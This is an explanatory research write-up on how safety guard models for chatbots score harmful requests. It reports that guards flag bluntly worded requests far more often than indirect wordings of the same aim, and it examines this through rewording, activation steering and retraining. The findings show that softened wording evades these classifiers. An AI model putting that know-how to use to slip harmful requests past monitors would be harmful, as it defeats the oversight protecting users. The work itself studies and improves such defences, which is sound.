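Refusal phrases can change how a guard scores a reply. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that scores for requests similarly depend on bluntness, which is how openly a request states its aim. Someone who wants a window opened can remark that the room is stuffy, ask a person to open the window, or order them to do it, all with the same aim. A guard that tracked harm should give a harmful request much the same score however bluntly it is put. The paper is a single-author preprint, but it tests this one cue by editing the text, by steering and by retraining.

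### One aim in three wordings

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and prepared an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct one states it plainly, and the blunt one states it without any softening. The original request was used as whichever version it fit best, and Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, wrote the other two. Two Claude models then rated the explicitness of each version from 1 to 10 and checked that the aim had stayed the same. Karne kept a set only if both models found the aim unchanged and the average rating rose by at least two points from each level to the next. The average ratings were 3.3 for the indirect versions, 6.2 for the direct and 9.1 for the blunt.

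Two people checked 100 of these sets. One judged that the versions made the same request in 97% of them, and the other in all of them. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of sets, but ranked all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% expected from guessing. They mostly ranked the direct version as blunter than the blunt one. The difference between indirect wording and the other two levels is therefore well supported, but the difference between direct and blunt is doubtful.

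The versions differ in more than tone. Karne's instructions allowed the blunt version to mention that an act is illegal or whom it would hurt. These details don't change what an answer could be used for, but they remove doubt about the writer's purpose, and a careful rater could reasonably take them into account. The versions also differ in length, with medians of 46 tokens for indirect, 20 for direct and 32 for blunt. Length alone can't explain a steady rise in flags from indirect to blunt, because the direct versions are the shortest. The extra words in the indirect versions might still dilute the harmful part, as longer inputs did in the *LongGuard* experiments.

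Softer wording could also make a request less harmful by inviting a milder answer. Karne tested this on 344 requests that a chat model had answered when worded softly but not when worded bluntly. Two automatic graders judged the answers against the original requests, and both found a harmful answer for 86% of the requests. At least for these requests, softer wording mostly left the harm unchanged.

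### Flags and rankings

Karne set each guard's threshold so that the guard flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary messages to a chatbot, and kept that threshold for all three levels. The table also gives the area under the curve (AUC) for distinguishing harmful requests from those messages.

| Guard | Indirect flagged | Direct flagged | Blunt flagged | AUC, indirect | AUC, blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
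| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The two measures are compatible. On average, WildGuard scored an indirect harmful request higher than 96% of ordinary messages, but it flagged only requests that scored higher than about 99% of them. Most of the guards still ranked harmful text well above ordinary text when the wording was indirect, though Llama Guard 3 did this much less reliably.

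Ordinary chat is an easy comparison, so good ranking doesn't show that the guards detected the harm. A guard that detected only the topic, such as weapons or fraud, would also rank the harmful requests above questions about recipes. A harder test would compare them with harmless requests on the same topics, written at the same three levels.

The smallest rise, in gpt-oss-safeguard, is hard to interpret. This OpenAI model reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict, which might make it less sensitive to wording. But its scores are so close to the maximum that numerical noise decided some verdicts. Between 17% and 25% of verdicts changed from one run to the next, so Karne took the majority verdict from three runs.

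The sources of the requests suggest why guards might depend on bluntness. Of the 647 original requests, Karne's procedure classed 335 as blunt, 298 as direct and only 14 as indirect. If the guards' training data are similar, they contain very few harmful requests with an implied aim, a gap like the one for harmful replies with refusal phrases.

Bluntness also changed the activations. Using the same kind of difference between averages as Zhao and colleagues, Karne computed a harm direction inside two guards from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. A request's harm reading is its position along that direction, measured in standard deviations of the readings for ordinary messages. The average reading across all 647 requests, calculated from the published group averages, rose from 1.4 for indirect wording to 3.8 for blunt wording in Llama Guard 3, and from 2.6 to 4.4 in Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard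 flagged 40% of the indirect requests, but this reading alone would flag only about 26%, so the guard must also use something else.

### People and guards on implied harm

Karne's human checkers saw the three versions side by side, so their answers don't show how harmful an indirect request looks by itself. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, come closer to measuring this. They attached harmful reasons to five kitchen tasks for robots, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. Each of the 51 reasons had an implied, a stated and a blunt version, along with a harmless control of similar length, while the task stayed the same. The table gives the share of instructions that each guard flagged, and the share of a sample that people labelled harmful.

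| | Harmless control | Implied | Stated | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 6% | 33% | 92% |
| WildGuard | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0% | 2% | 94% |
| People | 10% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

People's verdicts also depended on bluntness, but they rose 18 points from implied to blunt wording, while the guards' rose 86 to 98 points. These guards therefore weren't predicting these raters' verdicts. This evidence is useful because most tests in the field can't separate a guard's verdict from a rater's.

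The evidence is also limited. Only two people did the rating, and they called 10% of the harmless controls harmful. The study covers one simulated kitchen and shares an author with the first, so it isn't an independent replication. The thresholds came from chat messages, and robot instructions may differ from the guards' training data. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the guards detected the blunt versions of the same instructions.

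### Adding bluntness to the activations

Rewording a request changes many things at once. To isolate bluntness inside the network, Karne steered Qwen3Guard without changing the text. At each chosen layer $\ell$, Karne subtracted the activations for the indirect version of a request from those for the blunt version, and averaged the differences over half of the requests. Scaling the result to length 1 gives the bluntness direction $e_\ell$. For requests from the other half, the activations at every token became

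$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, s_\ell\, e_\ell,$$

where $s_\ell$ is the average size of the shift from indirect to blunt wording. Setting $\alpha = 1$ therefore adds one average step, and $\alpha = 0.5$ adds half a step. Karne made the change at eight layers together, in the middle part of the network where the harm direction best separated harmful from harmless text.

Karne ran three comparisons. The first used the bluntness direction with the part that lay along the guard's harm direction removed. The second used a bluntness direction computed from 450 ordinary, harmless requests rewritten at the same three levels. The third used random directions of the same size. All the steered requests were indirect, harmful ones that a chat model had answered, and the guard originally flagged 26% of them.

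| Size of push ($\alpha$) | Bluntness | Bluntness, harm direction removed | Bluntness from harmless text | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 37% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The first column of results isn't surprising by itself. Even a guard that tracked harm perfectly would need an internal state that represented harm, and strengthening that state would make it flag almost anything. Blunt versions of harmful requests might well activate that state more strongly.

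The direction from harmless text is much harder to reconcile with the idea that the guard responds only to harm. It captures the difference between hinting at something harmless and asking for it openly, so shifting activations along it should not change the verdicts of a guard that detects only harm. Yet half a step raised the flag rate from 26% to 70%. Random shifts of the same size had almost no effect, so general damage can't explain the increase.

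Removing the harm direction from the bluntness direction left about half of the effect, a rise of 31 points instead of 65. This figure could be too high or too low. After the removal, Karne scaled the remaining direction back to its original length. If the bluntness direction had a cosine of 0.6 with the harm direction, for example, the remainder would have length 0.8, and restoring it to 1 would make that part of the shift 25% stronger.

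The harm direction itself causes the opposite error. Shifting activations half a step along the direction learned from harmless text raised the harm reading by 2.5 standard deviations, about as much as the 2.4 from the direction learned from harmful requests. The harm direction therefore seems to include bluntness, perhaps because the harmful examples that defined it were blunter than the harmless ones. Removing it would then also remove some of the bluntness. A rising harm reading is also weaker evidence than its name implies that a guard judges a request more harmful.

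### How far the steering result goes

Half a step is a larger push than it sounds because a change at one layer mostly carries over to the next, where the experiment adds another, so eight pushes can accumulate. For a largely overlapping group of requests, rewording the text changed Qwen3Guard's harm reading by 2.1 standard deviations, slightly less than half a step of steering did. The main result still holds for smaller pushes. A fifth of a step along the direction from harmless text moved the reading by only 1.1 standard deviations but raised the flagging rate to 47%. Karne limits the main results to pushes of at most one full step because random pushes of two steps began to damage the guard.

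Karne describes the steering result as consistent with the other findings, not as proof of them. It covers one guard and one type of intervention, and Karne didn't try single layers or other ways of finding directions. Removing one direction also doesn't rule out that other directions still carry information about harm.

Another possibility is that the direction represents how clearly a request states its aim. Bluntness seldom triggers a flag by itself, since Qwen3Guard flagged only 1.4% of a set of harmless requests in their original wording and 0.6% in indirect wording. It probably strengthens a signal from the content. It is sensible for a guard to be more confident about a harmful aim when the writer states it openly, but the guard then gives too little weight to an aim that is easy to infer. Steering harmless requests on alarming subjects would test this account. If the guard began to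 flag them, it would be treating bluntness as harm even where there was no harmful aim to clarify.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) reports a related effect of vocabulary, rather than bluntness, in eight chat models. It combines 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each containing a harm-related word and a neutral word of the same length. Both words appear with the same prompts, so averaging the differences in activations largely cancels out the prompts' own content. On new prompts and words, larger shifts along the resulting direction went with larger rises in refusals, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.77. In each model, the correlation beat those for at least 997 of 1,000 random directions. This suggests that one shared direction carries part of the effect of many different alarming words, but the result concerns refusals by chat models, and a correlation doesn't show that the shift causes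 them.

### Retraining on matched wordings

If a guard depends on bluntness because of its training data, different data should weaken the dependence. Karne tested this by training Qwen3Guard further on 450 of the requests and keeping 197 for testing. Each version of the training set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, with some repeated where necessary. Karne trained three copies of the model on each version and again adjusted each copy's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary messages.

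The table shows the share of texts that the guard flagged. The first results column covers the 105 indirect harmful test requests that a chat model had answered. The other two columns show false alarms, one on harmless requests in indirect wording and the other on harmless XSTest questions that contain alarming words.

| Training data | Indirect harmful | Indirect harmless | XSTest harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
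| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless messages | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful at three levels, ordinary harmless messages | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words at three levels and a penalty for drifting | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

After training on harmful requests at all three levels, the guard caught nearly all the indirect ones, but it also flagged about one in six harmless requests with indirect wording. Karne concludes that the guard had learned to treat indirectness itself as harm. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels to the training data removed nearly all of these false alarms but lowered detection by 9 points. Some of the earlier detections presumably came from flagging anything indirect.

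The local mutual information that Tasawong and colleagues used for words explains why the second training set gives indirectness no value as a cue. Suppose that none of the ordinary messages is indirect. In the set with only harmful rewrites, 450 of 2,700 examples are then indirect and all of them are harmful, so

$$\text{LMI} = \frac{450}{2700}\,\log\frac{1}{0.5} \approx 0.12.$$

Adding 450 harmless indirect examples makes half of the indirect examples harmful, the same share as in the whole set. The fraction inside the logarithm becomes 0.5/0.5, so the value falls to zero. A guard can no longer reduce its training loss by using indirectness alone.

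The guard may have learned to flag text that reads like Claude's rewriting, as well as indirect text, because Claude wrote most of the rewrites while the ordinary harmless messages came from real users. Harmless rewrites in the test would then raise false alarms too. Either way, the guard used a style that had appeared under only one label. Testing the guard on blunt, machine-written harmless requests would show how much of the 16% comes from the rewriting.

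Retraining Llama Guard 3 produced the same pattern, with larger side effects. Training on harmful requests worded at three levels of directness raised its detection of indirect harmful requests from 5% to 99%, but it also flagged 38% of indirect harmless requests. Adding harmless requests at three levels cut these false alarms to 1.3% and lowered detection to 90%. No independent team appears to have repeated the retraining or the steering.

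### Styles that occur under one label

The XSTest column has a similar explanation. False alarms there rose from 0.4% to 13.7% after training on the original harmful requests, without any rewrites. Those requests contained harm words and the ordinary messages mostly didn't, so the words predicted the harmful label. In Llama Guard 3, the rate reached 37%.

To weaken this link, Karne added 450 harmless requests that contained harm words, again at all three levels. This reduced Qwen3Guard's false alarms on XSTest from 9.4% to 6.8%, and using 1,500 such requests instead made no further difference. Adding a penalty on harmless examples brought the rate to 4.8%. With $t_k$ as the original guard's probability for each possible verdict and $s_k$ as the retrained guard's, the penalty is

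$$\sum_k s_k \log\frac{s_k}{t_k}.$$

The penalty is zero when the retrained guard agrees with the original and grows as the retrained guard moves away. The improvement from the penalty is uncertain because the error ranges of the two results overlap. Even the best retrained guard raised more false alarms on XSTest than the original.

OR-Bench produced the opposite shortcut. Adding 1,350 of its harmless requests to the harmful originals and ordinary messages cut the guard's detection of indirect harmful requests from 42% to 4%. Karne's explanation is that OR-Bench requests are often indirect and close to harmful subjects, so the guard learned to treat that style as safe.

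Training on examples at every level of bluntness gave only partial protection. When Karne added the OR-Bench requests to a training set with harmful and harmless requests at three levels of bluntness, the guard still caught 91% of the indirect harmful test requests. But its detection rate on an outside benchmark's harmful requests in persuasive styles fell from 36% to under 4%. Indirect wording appeared under both labels in this training set, so the guard must have picked up some narrower feature of OR-Bench's style that wasn't balanced across the labels.

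Karne's general rule is that each addition to a guard's training data brings a style of wording with it, and a style that occurs under only one label becomes a shortcut. The refusal phrases that Feng and colleagues studied fit this rule. So does a fault in an early version of *HaloGuard 1.0*, whose developers had translated only the harmful examples into other languages. The guard then gave very high harm scores to harmless sentences in non-Latin scripts, including a Chinese remark about nice weather. The developers responded by translating harmful requests together with their harmless counterparts, for 46 languages. This is a company's account of its own product, but the example is clear because a sentence's script is obviously not evidence of harm.

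Karne's rewrites leave the topics of the requests mostly unchanged. The harmful requests concern topics such as violence and fraud, while most of the harmless ones come from everyday chat, so a retrained guard could ignore bluntness and still decide largely by topic. The training pairs in *HaloGuard 1.0* make that harder because the two prompts in each pair share a topic. The final guard does well on standard benchmarks, but its developers don't compare it with a version trained without the pairs, and many other parts of the training could explain the results.

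*SafetyPairs* (2025) directly compares training on paired and unpaired images. Each pair contains an unsafe image and an edited version that differs only in the feature that makes the original unsafe. With 2 to 32 training images per class, small classifiers trained with these pairs beat ones trained on unpaired images. Pairs should help most when data are scarce, because a handful of unrelated examples will often differ by chance in background or colour as well as in safety. The tests drew on the same collection of pairs, which may have favoured the classifiers trained with them.

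Pinneri and Louizos's consistency training, which varies the wording without adding new labels, also had mixed results on unfamiliar styles. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, these styles changed 37% of the confidently unsafe verdicts after the training, down from 58%, but 10.0% of the confidently safe ones, up from 6.5%. Like the OR-Bench result, this suggests that guards learn to ignore the variations in their training data but not style in general.

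### Inside the retrained guard

Retraining may have changed only how Qwen3Guard turns its activations into a verdict. To check, Karne measured the harm reading again in each retrained guard, setting a new threshold that 1% of ordinary messages exceeded. The table covers the indirect harmful requests that a chat model had answered, and shows how many exceeded this threshold and how many the guard flagged.

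| Training data | Above the harm-reading threshold | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13% | 26% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless messages | 42% | 51% |
| Harmful and harmless at three levels | 95% | 95% |
| The same, plus harm words and the penalty | 69% | 95% |

Retraining with matched wordings changed the activations as well as the verdicts, and the harm reading began to detect requests whose aim was only implied. The original guard probably already had much of the information it needed. Training on 450 requests is unlikely to teach a network what fraud or burglary involves, yet the retrained guard recognised indirect requests it had never seen. The new data more likely strengthened the connection between that information and the harm reading.

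The results in this table look somewhat better than they should because 450 of the 647 requests were also in the training data, and they come from one training run per data set. The last row also shows that a guard's verdict can change more than its harm reading. With a weaker penalty, 94% of the requests crossed the threshold instead of 69%, but the guard flagged almost the same share, 96%. Two guards can therefore give nearly identical verdicts while differing substantially along the direction used to measure harm.
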